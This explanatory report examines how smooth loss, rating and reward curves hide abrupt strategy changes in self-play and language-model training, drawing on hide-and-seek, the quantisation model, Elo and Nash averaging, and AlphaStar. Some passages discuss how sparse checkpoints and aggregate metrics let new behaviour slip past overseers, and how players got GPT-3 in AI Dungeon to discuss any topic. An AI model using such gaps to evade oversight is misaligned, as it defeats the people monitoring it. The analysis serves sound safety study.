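# Smooth Training Curves and Sudden New Behaviour in Self-Play and Open-Ended Learning

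## Smooth curves and sudden behaviour: the basic terms

People training a system to play a game or continue text usually track its progress with a few summary numbers, such as average error, win rate or skill rating. These numbers often improve steadily throughout training, but the system's behaviour can change much less evenly. Sometimes a strategy that no earlier version used appears within a short stretch of the run.

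In 2019, researchers at OpenAI had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a space with boxes and ramps that the agents could move and lock in place. After about 380 million games, according to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the seekers began to climb onto boxes and ride them to the hiders' shelters. The reward curve showed only which side was doing better, so nobody could have predicted box-riding from it. The researchers had expected no new strategies after an earlier one, in which the hiders kept the ramps out of the seekers' reach.

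### The vocabulary of a training run

A training run adjusts a program's internal numbers, called parameters, in many small steps, each meant to improve a score slightly. For agents that act in a world, the score is a *reward*. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which the agent receives an observation and picks an action at each moment, and the world moves to a new state and returns a reward. Training aims for the largest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. In hide-and-seek, the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the reverse. Agents got no reward for touching a box, so boxes were useful only for helping a team hide or find.

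Language models learn by reducing a *loss*, a penalty that shrinks as their predictions improve. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. The loss that developers plot is the average penalty over a very large number of tokens.

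In *self-play*, an agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponent improves along with the learner, which makes the reward hard to interpret. A win rate that stays near one half may mean that both sides are getting better or that neither is. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post on its hide-and-seek work, gives this as a reason not to judge progress by reward.

*Open-ended training* is a wider idea, in which the training process keeps producing new tasks, opponents or solutions with no fixed end point. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) describes such systems as typically having no fixed objective, while both the agent and its surroundings keep changing. Hide-and-seek falls somewhere in between, because its objective never changed but each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve.

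When the opponent keeps changing, developers often replace the win rate with a *rating*, a single number fitted to the results of many matches. Chess federations rate players this way, and the gap between two ratings gives a predicted chance of winning. A rating is a more reliable measure than reward of whether a new version beats the old ones. However, OpenAI points out that a rating can rise because of a new behaviour or because an old one is done better, and developers cannot tell which from the rating alone.

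*Coverage* measures how much of a space of possibilities a system has reached, like the share of a city's streets that someone has walked. It depends on how the space is defined. In comparison runs for hide-and-seek, OpenAI rewarded agents for reaching situations they had seldom visited. One version defined a situation only by where the boxes stood on the floor, and another by everything the agents could observe. These agents moved objects about without any apparent purpose, while the agents that played hide-and-seek built shelters. A system can therefore increase its coverage without doing anything a person would find interesting.

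Average loss, ratings and coverage are *aggregate metrics*, which summarise performance over many words, opponents or places in one number. A *qualitative shift*, by contrast, is a change in what the system does. For example, a cyclist who starts taking the ferry to work has made a qualitative shift, while one who rides the usual route a minute faster has only improved an aggregate metric.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved at one moment of training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) published 154 checkpoints for each of 16 language models. They saved one before training began, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps until the run ended at step 143,000. Anyone can load these checkpoints and test what the model could do at each point.

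A *seed* fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. These choices can have a large effect. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a small language model, scrambled its last layers in 80 random ways, and continued training each version on the same mixture of text. They then gave every version a multiple-choice exam. One group scored close to zero because those models had not learned to answer in the required format, while another scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. Someone who trained only one version could not tell whether its score was due to luck.

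### Training time and model size

Much confusion about sudden change comes from mixing up two kinds of graph that look alike. One has training time on the horizontal axis and follows a single system. The other has model size on the horizontal axis, and each point is a different model, trained separately. Biderman and colleagues call these two axes training and scaling.

The best-known claims about sudden abilities in language models concern the size axis. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example, three-digit addition by versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. No version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got more than 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion version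 got 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. These figures don't show when the largest model learned to add during its own training, or how quickly. The graphs in Wei and colleagues' paper can be mistaken for a record of progress during training because their horizontal axis is "training compute", the total amount of arithmetic used to train each model.

A jump between neighbouring points can also mean different things on each axis. Successive checkpoints are the same network at slightly different points in training, whereas models of neighbouring sizes are different networks with unrelated random starts. Zhao and colleagues note that even using the same seed number for both sizes does not meaningfully link them. A jump from one size to the next may therefore reflect size, chance, or both. In their experiments on a counting task, with identical data and settings, some seeds produced a sharp jump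 as the models grew and others an almost straight line.

A change can depend on both model size and training time. Biderman and colleagues measured how strongly a model's accuracy on a task correlated with how often the task's terms appeared in its training text. After step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training, this correlation appeared in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, in what they call a phase change. It was largely absent in smaller models. Seeing both effects required checkpoints from models of several sizes, because a researcher would have attributed the change to size if they had only the finished models, or to training time if they had only one large model's checkpoints.

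Self-play runs and evolutionary searches mostly show change over time, whereas the debate about emergent abilities is mostly about scale, so findings from one do not automatically apply to the other. Ganguli and colleagues mention a similar abrupt pattern within single runs on algorithmic tasks, called "grokking", but they treat it separately from their examples of scale.

### What "sudden" can mean

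A change may be fast compared with the length of the run. If a behaviour goes from one attempt in a hundred to nine in ten within 1,000 steps of a 143,000-step run, the change takes up 0.7% of the run. Measuring this requires an *onset*, the first step at which the behaviour crosses a stated frequency or score, and a different threshold gives a different onset. The scale of the graph also affects how sudden a change looks. Model-size graphs usually space the sizes by multiples, so that each tenfold increase takes up the same width. GPT-3's rise in addition accuracy from 8% to 80% therefore looks like a jump between adjacent sizes, although the larger model was more than thirteen times as large.

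A change may also seem sudden only because the measurements were too far apart. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a change that takes 900 steps can leave the same record as one that takes a single step. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raise the equivalent problem for model size in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They could test four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, which leaves a 26-fold gap between the last two.

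They add that a small test can hide a gradual start. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. A slow rise from rare to occasional success then looks like the sudden appearance of an ability.

Finally, a change may be sudden only in the sense that observers did not expect it. OpenAI wrote that its agents found strategies "we did not know our environment supported", which tells us what the researchers knew but not how long the agents took to find the strategies. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish capabilities that develop discontinuously from those that human observers did not expect, and complain that writers on language models use "emergence" loosely for either. In their own account, which comes from the study of complex systems, emergence need not be abrupt.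 For example, bulk quantities such as mass and pressure describe a fluid well without reference to single molecules, and this requires no sudden change.

A behaviour can be sudden in one sense but not in another. Someone who repeats the hide-and-seek run today will expect box-riding, however quickly it spreads once it starts, though they may be wrong about when it will appear. Ganguli and colleagues cite experiments on Atari games in which changing only the random seed altered the results considerably. People can be surprised even when the system has not changed. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic. The model already had those abilities, but the game's makers had not realised it. A steady climb can also look sudden if researchers measure it only twice, once near the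 bottom and once near the top.

### Two questions

A smooth aggregate metric can hide abrupt changes. Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a language model's performance on one task, which is a tiny slice of what the model does, to predicting the weather on a single day, which is much harder than predicting a seasonal average. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) goes further, arguing that a smooth loss curve can be the sum of many separate breakthroughs. But a particular reported jump may not be real, since Schaeffer and colleagues show that the choice of score can make a smooth improvement look like a leap.

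Whether emergent abilities appear suddenly is still disputed, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that some jumps disappear when smoother scores are used. Others remain, partly in the form of runs that split into two groups depending on the random seed.

The other question is whether anyone can predict such a change, either from the smooth curve itself or from a *precursor*, another measurement that regularly moves first. Someone might predict only that something will change, or might also name the behaviour or even the step at which it will appear. A warning also has to come early enough to be useful and must not go off in every run, because people ignore warnings that go off too often.

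*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) acknowledges that an open-ended search often produces results so far from its starting conditions that predicting them may seem intractable, but suggests that some higher-level regularities could still be predictable. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the chance that a run succeeds rises gradually with model size, even where the most common outcome changes abruptly. Forecasters might therefore be able to make a more modest prediction, estimating the odds of success without knowing how any single run will turn out.

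The answers matter to developers in practice. Ganguli and colleagues argue that smooth, predictable improvement makes large models a safer investment, because a company can calculate what it must spend to reach a given loss. But the company may release the model without knowing what else it can do. Schaeffer and colleagues are sceptical about emergence, but they describe the worry that a larger model might acquire a dangerous capability without warning.

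*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* argues that the rules overseers set for an open-ended system can go out of date, since a constraint that suits the agent at one stage may not hold it later. Even *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), which advocates building such systems, treats solving their safety problems as a minimum specification. For the people running the training, much of the practical problem is deciding how often to save and test a checkpoint. If a new behaviour can become established between two tests, the system will already be using it by the second.

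## Why a smooth curve can hide abrupt changes: averages and ratings

An aggregate metric combines results over tasks, opponents or attempts, so it can rise steadily while one of its parts changes abruptly. How this happens, and where to look for the change, depend on what the metric combines.

### Adding up many skills

Suppose a test covers 1,000 skills with equal weight and reports the mean score out of 100. Between two checkpoints, the model goes from always failing at one skill to always succeeding, and the mean rises by 0.1 points. If an unchanged model's score varies between evaluations with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, that rise is too small to notice by evaluating each checkpoint once. An evaluator would need about 200 evaluations of each checkpoint for the difference to reach two standard errors.

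If the model learns all 1,000 skills this way, at moments spread evenly over the run, the mean rises in what looks like a straight line. It would look the same if the model improved steadily at every skill. The mean jumps visibly only if the model learns many skills at about the same time. Fifty new skills at one checkpoint, for instance, would add 5 points.

Real skills do not have equal weight, since a language model needs some of them in almost every sentence and others once in a million. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this difference. They wanted to explain why a language model's average loss falls along a regular curve, a power law, as the model or its training data grows, while particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. They call a skill or piece of knowledge a *quantum* and make three assumptions:

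- A model has either learned a quantum or not, with nothing in between.
- Models learn the quanta in order of usefulness, the most useful first.
- The frequency with which predictions need the k-th quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

The simplest version also assumes that each prediction depends on only one quantum, and that learning any quantum lowers the loss on the predictions that need it from the same high value to the same low one. Once the model has learned the first n quanta, the loss above its floor is proportional to how often predictions need one of the others:

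excess loss after n quanta ∝ (n+1)^−(α+1) + (n+2)^−(α+1) + … ≈ n^−α / α

The excess loss therefore falls as n^−α, a power law. Learning the n-th quantum removes a fraction of about α/n of the excess that remains. With α = 0.4, the hundredth quantum removes about 0.4% of it and the ten-thousandth about 0.004%. The theory thus predicts visible steps early on and an increasingly smooth curve later, even though the model learns every quantum as abruptly as the first.

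Michaud and colleagues need further assumptions to turn this into a curve over model size or training time. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls as a power law in model size with exponent α. If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often predictions need it, the loss falls as a power law in training steps with the smaller exponent α/(α+1).

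### How well the quantisation model has held up

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data they had built to fit it. Each input was a string of bits, part of which identified one of 500 subtasks for a small network to do. Each subtask was to decide whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed the power law, with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the mean loss fell smoothly. The mean loss fell faster than the theory predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 for training steps instead of about 0.29, because the network learned rare subtasks faster than expected. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work in a real network, but it cannot show that ordinary text has the same structure, because the researchers put the separate skills into the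 data themselves.

They used the Pythia language models for that. Across the six smallest, loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, which implies that the use of skills should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08. They then took 10,000 correct predictions by the smallest model, grouped them by the parameters each one depended on, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes had a slope of −1.24. They put the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and when they applied it to the bit-string data, where the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The agreement between −1.08 and −1.24 is therefore weak evidence.

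A bigger difficulty is that most individual predictions improved at several model sizes rather than in one jump. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such predictions draw on several quanta, and call them polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes. But enough small jumps can reproduce any gradual curve, so this explanation is hard to refute. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to assume a smooth underlying process, and that some of the sharp drops in loss could be noise, because they had only one training run for each model size.

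Later work has mostly challenged the original theory's assumptions about order and timing. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues, including Michaud, trained a network on two tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The original theory predicts that the rare task should take ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long, and it started to improve rapidly just as the network finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect and attribute it to optimisers, the rules that turn errors into parameter changes. Some optimisers move each parameter by a similar amount however weak the signal, so a rare skill makes little progress while a common one dominates the signal, then catches up quickly once the common one is learned.

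If a model learns skills one after another, like falling dominoes, the scaling exponents for model size and training steps should be equal. Liu and colleagues compare this prediction with fits to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, which gave 0.34 for size and, in a later reanalysis, 0.37 for steps. The original theory predicts a step exponent of about 0.25 from a size exponent of 0.34. In Liu and colleagues' own bit-string experiments, the step exponents tended to lie between the two predictions.

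*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantisation model for treating skills as independent, though many build on others. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extend the model to include these dependencies. The network next learns the skill with the highest ratio of demand (how often examples need it) to difficulty, given what it already knows. In an experiment with 64 bit-string tasks of equal difficulty, the network usually learned the more frequent tasks first, and the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the fall for the median task. In another experiment, each task had one part of its own and one part shared with other tasks. The loss on one such task dropped to a plateau when the network learned one part, and collapsed when it learned the other.

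Minniti and colleagues also varied how often the training data included a complex task compared with the simpler one it was built on. At a ratio of 1.1 the network learned the simple tasks first, but at a ratio of 5 it learned most of the complex ones directly. Changing the data can change the order in which a network learns the same skills, which makes it harder to forecast when one of them will appear.

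Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on ordinary text in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, following the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took its midpoint as the time when the model learned the token. When they lined the tokens up by these times, the drops in loss had very similar shapes. Adding up copies of one standard drop, placed at the measured times, closely reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell. In their examples from three independent runs, the loss on the same token dropped at about the same time in each run.

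Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to give extra weight to text whose tokens the model was due to learn in a given stretch of training, and the validation loss (the loss on held-out text) fell 11% faster. This is better evidence than a matching exponent, although fitting an S-curve to a noisy series will produce a midpoint even when the drop is gradual. The evidence is also about tokens, and a model that gets better at predicting one word in one sentence has not necessarily started to do anything new.

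The power law alone does not show that skills are discrete, because other theories produce it too. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives it from the sizes of the barriers that a network must cross during learning. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for training data without counting skills, using measurable statistics of text such as how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. Other papers use the quantisation model without testing its assumption that skills are discrete. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to argue that a more expressive network can learn more skills on the same budget, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to work out how the value of a bigger model depends on the amount of unique text.

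Michaud and colleagues point out that performance on a task should improve gradually if the skills it needs are spread widely along the learning order, and suddenly if it needs one skill or several that are close together. If the theory is right, someone who could estimate how often a skill would help to predict the training text could also estimate when the model would learn it. This frequency is fixed for a given body of text, but in self-play it changes with the opponents, because a defence against a particular attack is useless until an opponent uses that attack.

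### What a rating leaves out

The most common rating system is Elo, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Equal ratings give a win rate of 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The 400 in the formula is a convention that sets the size of a point. Solving the formula for the lead gives 400 × log10(P/(1 − P)), where P is the win rate.

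Suppose a training run has produced a pool of 100 agents that all win half their games against one another, and a new agent wins 55% of its games against the pool. Its rating will be about 35 points higher than theirs. It may play the old strategy slightly better and win 55% of its games against every agent. Or it may have found a new strategy that wins every game against half the pool and only 10% of games against the other half. The average is 55% in both cases, so the rating is the same. On a chart that covers thousands of points, a gain of 35 looks like ordinary progress.

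Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case of this problem. Each move beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all three get the same Elo rating. Elo then predicts that rock will beat scissors 50% of the time, when in fact rock always wins.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a general account of what a rating keeps and what it discards. They describe a game by a number φ(v, w) for every pair of agents, which is positive if v tends to beat w and negative if it tends to lose. For instance, φ can be the win rate minus one half. A game is *transitive* if each agent has a rating f and φ(v, w) is simply f(v) − f(w). It is *cyclic* if every agent's wins against some opponents are exactly balanced by losses to others. They prove that any such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part:

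φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)

For a finite pool, f(v) is v's average result against the whole pool, and c(v, w) is the part of the result between v and w that the difference in their ratings doesn't explain. In rock-paper-scissors, f is zero for all three moves, so c accounts for every result. Balduzzi and colleagues note that few games are explained entirely by f or entirely by c. A chart of ratings shows only f, so it doesn't show a change that is entirely in c.

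This matters for self-play because the method assumes the game is transitive. Each new version trains to beat the last, and if beating the last version means beating all the earlier ones, the agents keep getting stronger. Balduzzi and colleagues show how this fails in a game where agents are points on a disc and each agent does best against opponents a quarter turn round from it. Every new version can beat its predecessor while the sequence just goes round the disc. Each step is a real change of strategy, but the average result against the whole disc stays at zero. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, trained agents with several kinds of self-play in a simple environment and found such cycles during training.

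Ratings also depend on who is in the pool. If someone adds a second copy of scissors, rock now beats two of its three opponents and moves to the top, although rock itself hasn't changed. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to deal with this. The method subtracts one half from every win rate in the full table, then looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, which here means a mixture of agents that no single agent beats on average. If several mixtures qualify, it takes the most even one, which Hernandez and colleagues note is unique for such a table. Each agent's score is its average result against this mixture. With two copies of scissors, rock and paper each get a third of the weight, the copies get a sixth each, and all four agents score zero.

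Nash averaging distinguishes the two newcomers with the same Elo rating. The one that wins 55% against everybody takes all the weight, and the rest of the pool falls to −0.05. The one with the new strategy gets no weight, because half the pool nearly always beats it, and it scores zero like everyone else. Its only effect is on the weights of the old agents, where the share held by the half that beats it rises from 50% to about 56%. Nash averaging therefore corrects for duplicates and measures strength better, but it makes the more unusual newcomer even less visible than the Elo ratings do. That newcomer is obvious only in the table of pairwise results, where its row contains 100s and 10s and the other rows are all close to 50.

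A rating seems to leave out more at some levels of play than at others. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is strength and width is how many strategies of about that strength beat one another in cycles. The upper end is narrow because the outcome among the best players depends mostly on skill, and the lower end is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everybody. The middle is wide because it holds many styles that beat some rivals and lose to others.

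Part of this account is a proof. In many games, players have time to exchange signals through their moves before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. One can then construct strategies that use their opening moves to identify themselves, then play out whatever result a table gives for that pairing. If each player can send n bits, any table of wins and losses for 2^n strategies is possible, including one that forms a single cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues calculate 5.58 bits for noughts and crosses, enough for 47 strategies, and at least 1,000 bits for Go, which means a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. These strategies are weak and nobody would normally play them. The proof shows that long cycles exist in the middle of the spinning top, but not that a training run will go through them.

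Czarnecki and colleagues examined nine real games and reported finding the spinning-top shape in all of them. To measure the shape, they calculated the Nash equilibrium of a set of strategies, set aside the strategies in it as the strongest cluster, and repeated this with the rest. A cluster's position in the sequence gives its strength, and its size gives the width of the top at that level. The set contains only the strategies the researchers included, so the width depends partly on how they sampled them.

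They also used the nine games to study how many agents training needs. In a simplified, layered game in which every agent beats all agents in lower layers, they proved that training makes steady progress if each new agent has to beat every member of a population at least as large as the layer it is leaving. With a smaller population, training may cycle within a layer. On this account, most strategy changes that ratings miss should occur at intermediate strength, where there are many styles. Near the top, a successful new strategy should usually also raise the rating.

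### A rare behaviour that keeps growing

Averages and ratings also hide what happens inside a single agent. An agent often chooses between behaviours at random, with some more likely than others, and a new behaviour usually starts as something it does very rarely. Suppose an agent uses a new behaviour in a fraction p of its attempts. The odds of the behaviour are p/(1 − p), and the natural logarithm of the odds is called the *logit*. If every update multiplies the odds by the same factor e^s, the logit rises in a straight line:

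logit p(t) = logit p(0) + s × t

In a hypothetical run, a new behaviour starts at one attempt in 10,000, with s = 0.05, so its odds grow by about 5% per update. It earns a reward of 1, while the old behaviour earns 0.6.

| Update | Share of attempts | Rise in mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 46 | 0.1% | 0.0004 |
| 92 | 1% | 0.004 |
| 140 | 10% | 0.04 |
| 184 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 228 | 90% | 0.36 |
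| 276 | 99% | 0.396 |

The behaviour stays below 1% for about 92 updates, half the time it needs to reach 50%, and then goes from 10% to 90% in 88 updates. An observer would see a sudden change around update 184, but the odds of the behaviour grew at the same rate throughout. The mean reward shows the change late in this example. If the reward per attempt has a standard deviation of 0.5 and each evaluation uses 1,000 attempts, the rise reaches two standard errors only at around update 135, when the agent already uses the new behaviour in about 8% of attempts.

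A smaller advantage in reward makes the change slower and harder to see. One simple learning rule multiplies the weight of each behaviour by e^(η × reward) at every update, where η sets the speed of learning. The growth rate s is then η times the difference in reward, so the example above corresponds to η = 0.125. If the old behaviour earned 0.9 instead of 0.6, the new one would need about 737 updates to reach half of all attempts, and the mean reward would rise by only 0.1 in total. Ordinary improvement elsewhere could easily hide a rise that small.

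How rare a behaviour is at the start affects when it takes over but not how fast. A behaviour that starts ten times rarer follows the same curve 46 updates later. Two runs that differ only in their seed could therefore show the same kind of change at different times, because chance made the behaviour rarer at the start of one of them.

A constant s is a strong assumption that some learning rules violate. If training simply follows the slope of the mean reward, the logit moves at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), because an agent that rarely tries a behaviour gets little signal about it. The wait before the change is then much longer, and the change itself much sharper. If a behaviour starts at 0.01% of attempts, reaching 1% takes about 99% of the time needed to reach 50%. Extending a straight line through the early logits would therefore predict the change far too late. The S-shape alone is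 not enough to identify the learning rule. Wang and colleagues fit the same kind of curve to token losses, but only as a convenient description, and they measured the size of a penalty rather than the frequency of a behaviour.

### Where a warning could come from

Any early sign of such a change would have to appear in the frequency of the behaviour while it is still rare, measured as a logit rather than a percentage. With the numbers above, 10,000 attempts would contain about 10 examples of the behaviour at update 46 and about 31 at update 69. These counts give an estimate for s of 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.016, so one could predict that the behaviour will reach half of all attempts between roughly updates 155 and 240. This forecast is imprecise, but it comes more than 100 updates before the event, when the mean reward has risen by little more than 0.001.

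Such a warning requires many samples and closely spaced checkpoints. At a frequency of 0.01%, even 1,000 attempts would usually miss the behaviour. In the example, the behaviour becomes ten times more common every 46 updates, so someone who tested the agent every 200 updates would see it in almost no attempts at the first test and in most attempts at the second.

An evaluator can count uses of a known exploit by searching transcripts, but cannot search for a strategy that nobody has thought of. The formula also has no starting value for a behaviour that the agent never tries. The agent has to try the behaviour by chance before its growth can begin, and neither the frequency nor the reward indicates when that will happen. A behaviour that is growing may also stop growing. In self-play its advantage depends on the opponents, who may learn to counter it while it is still rare, so a rule that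 flagged every rising logit would also produce false alarms.

A mean score, a rating or an average reward can follow the same curve whether its parts change gradually or in jumps, so a developer can't tell from a steady climb whether an abrupt change is under way. To find out, they would have to keep the separate scores for each task, the full table of results between agents, and counts of individual behaviours.

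## Large self-play runs: AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and hide-and-seek

Few large self-play projects have published an account of their agents' behaviour alongside their scores. The best known are OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, its OpenAI Five system for the team video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. All three date from 2018 and 2019, and in each the agents' play changed qualitatively during training. The projects differ in the quality of their records and in how people noticed the changes.

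### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents went through six strategies, most of them responses to something the other team had just learned. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* gives the number of training games played before four of these changes in strategy.

| Strategy | Team | Approximate start |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early training |
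| Building shelters from locked boxes | Hiders | 25 million games |
| Using ramps to get over the walls | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the play area | Hiders | 110 million |
| Riding boxes to the shelter | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking every box before building | Hiders | Later, no figure |

The gaps between new strategies are very uneven. The hiders needed only about 10 million games to learn to defend against the ramps, and then no new strategy appeared for about 270 million. An observer would have had little reason to keep waiting, and the researchers had thought the ramp defence was the last stage.

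In a separate test of training speed, the standard setup took 34 hours to reach the ramp defence. At that pace, the defence came two or three hours after the first ramp attacks, and box-riding came almost three days after that. Someone who checked the agents every 24 hours could have seen shelters on the first day and locked ramps on the second without ever seeing a seeker use a ramp. In the same test, the ramp defence appeared after 132 million games instead of 110 million. The researchers don't explain the difference, but they may have used another run or another rule for when a stage begins. Either way, the timings in the table are rough.

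The main hide-and-seek graph shows reward averaged over three runs with different seeds. A new strategy does not always change the direction of this curve. In a footnote, the researchers note that the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned the right defence, which was to lock all the boxes. The researchers think teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before they could lock every box.

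The researchers discovered the strategies by watching games, then tracked them with statistics about objects. They recorded the furthest that any box or ramp moved and how many of each the agents had locked, both over the whole game and during the preparation phase, when the seekers cannot move. When the hiders learned to build shelters, they moved and locked many more boxes during preparation. When the seekers learned to use ramps, the ramps moved more in the main part of the game. Box-riding, the strategy that surprised the researchers most, increased box movement only slightly, which made it one of the hardest to see in the statistics.

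Such statistics are much easier to choose after seeing what the agents do. A count of locked boxes is an obvious choice once somebody has watched hiders lock boxes. The researchers don't claim that any of the statistics changed before the behaviour it tracked, and they warn that the statistics can be ambiguous, since the distance a box moved doesn't show where it went. They expect that in larger environments, devising enough of these measures will take too much work and relying on watching the agents will be impractical.

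In one variant of the game, a simple measure, the amount of food the hiders ate, did follow the stages. The food was in the middle of the area, and the hiders could eat it only while no seeker could see them. The amount they ate fell while the seekers were learning to chase, rose when the hiders learned to build shelters, levelled off when the seekers started to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to defend against ramps. Eating depended directly on how well the hiders were hidden, so each change in strategy affected how much they ate.

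### How easily the sequence breaks

Whether the agents reached all six stages depended on the training settings. The standard run used 64,000 short stretches of play for each update to the network. With half as many, the agents still reached the ramp defence after a similar number of games, but with 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged. The agents progressed as described when the part of the system that estimates future reward during training received information about the whole environment. When it received only what an agent could see, they did not get beyond ramp use with the same amount of computation.

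Variety in the environment also affected how many stages the agents reached. With randomly placed walls, they went through all six even when each team had a single player. Without walls, teams of one to three players reached four stages and one-against-one games reached only two, in some cases with hiders carrying boxes around as shields. The researchers could not have told from reward and rating curves which of these runs had more strategies still to come.

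In another variant, food kept reappearing at random places within a central square, so hiders did best if they built a shelter around the whole square. When the sides of the square were a sixth as long as those of the play area, the agents learned this after about 15 billion steps of experience. When the sides were a fifth as long, learning took about 45 billion steps. When they were a quarter as long, the agents settled on ignoring the food and building a small shelter for themselves, and they had not learned to enclose the square by the time the researchers stopped training.

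The researchers also failed to predict how hiders would protect food from seekers in another version of the game. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. After about 70 billion steps, the hiders instead learned to push the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still immobile and wall them in with boxes. Removing a small penalty for hiders who went near the walls halved the experience they needed to learn this, and extending it to the whole game doubled it.

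In *AgentGarten* (2026), a team at MirroS Lab had a pretrained AI model, which already had information about ramps and shelters, play hide-and-seek with one hider against one seeker. The agents saw only generated images of the scene from the player's viewpoint and acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each side reviewed its own play and added lessons to a written playbook for the next round. Hiders built shelters by the fourth round, within about 20 games, and seekers used a ramp to cross walls by the tenth, within about 50.

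The MirroS team warns against treating this as a direct efficiency comparison with OpenAI's 25 million and 100 million games. OpenAI's networks started with random parameters and had to discover that a ramp is useful, while the pretrained model had to learn how to do something it could already describe. Its training text from the web may even have included accounts of the 2019 experiment. The difference fits the idea that a behaviour takes longer to emerge when it is rarer at the start, though a single recorded run cannot show that this is the reason. The run does show that waiting times measured on one kind of agent are a poor guide to another.

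### AlphaStar's rating and its changing armies

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies from dozens of types of unit, and try to destroy each other's buildings. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019), the first account of its StarCraft II system, covers 14 days of training. DeepMind estimated the agents' ratings on the scale that Blizzard, the game's publisher, uses for human players. Agents that had only imitated human games started at around 3,000, and ratings climbed steadily to nearly 7,000, higher than those of the two professionals whom AlphaStar beat 5–0 each.

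The agents' strategies changed over the same two weeks. Early agents favoured risky surprise attacks, such as very quick rushes with Photon Cannons, which are armed towers. Later agents replaced these with strategies such as building more workers than usual to strengthen the economy. DeepMind's charts show that the mix of units also changed. Some new agents refined an older strategy, while others used entirely new build orders and armies. DeepMind could describe these changes because it saved copies of hundreds of agents and counted what they built. These counts are more objective than a description of style, but they don't capture changes in how an agent uses the same units.

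The final version trained for 44 days, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe. They organised training as a *league*, a growing collection of saved agents that serve as opponents. Twelve agents were learning at any one time, and by the end the league held almost 900 players. The learners had three different jobs:

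- *Main agents*, one for each of the game's three races, tried to beat everybody. They played about a third of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against saved players, meeting the ones they found hardest more often.
- *Main exploiters* trained to beat the current main agents. They could win with a trick that would fail against anyone else, because their purpose was to expose a weakness that the main agents would then have to fix.
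- *League exploiters* looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

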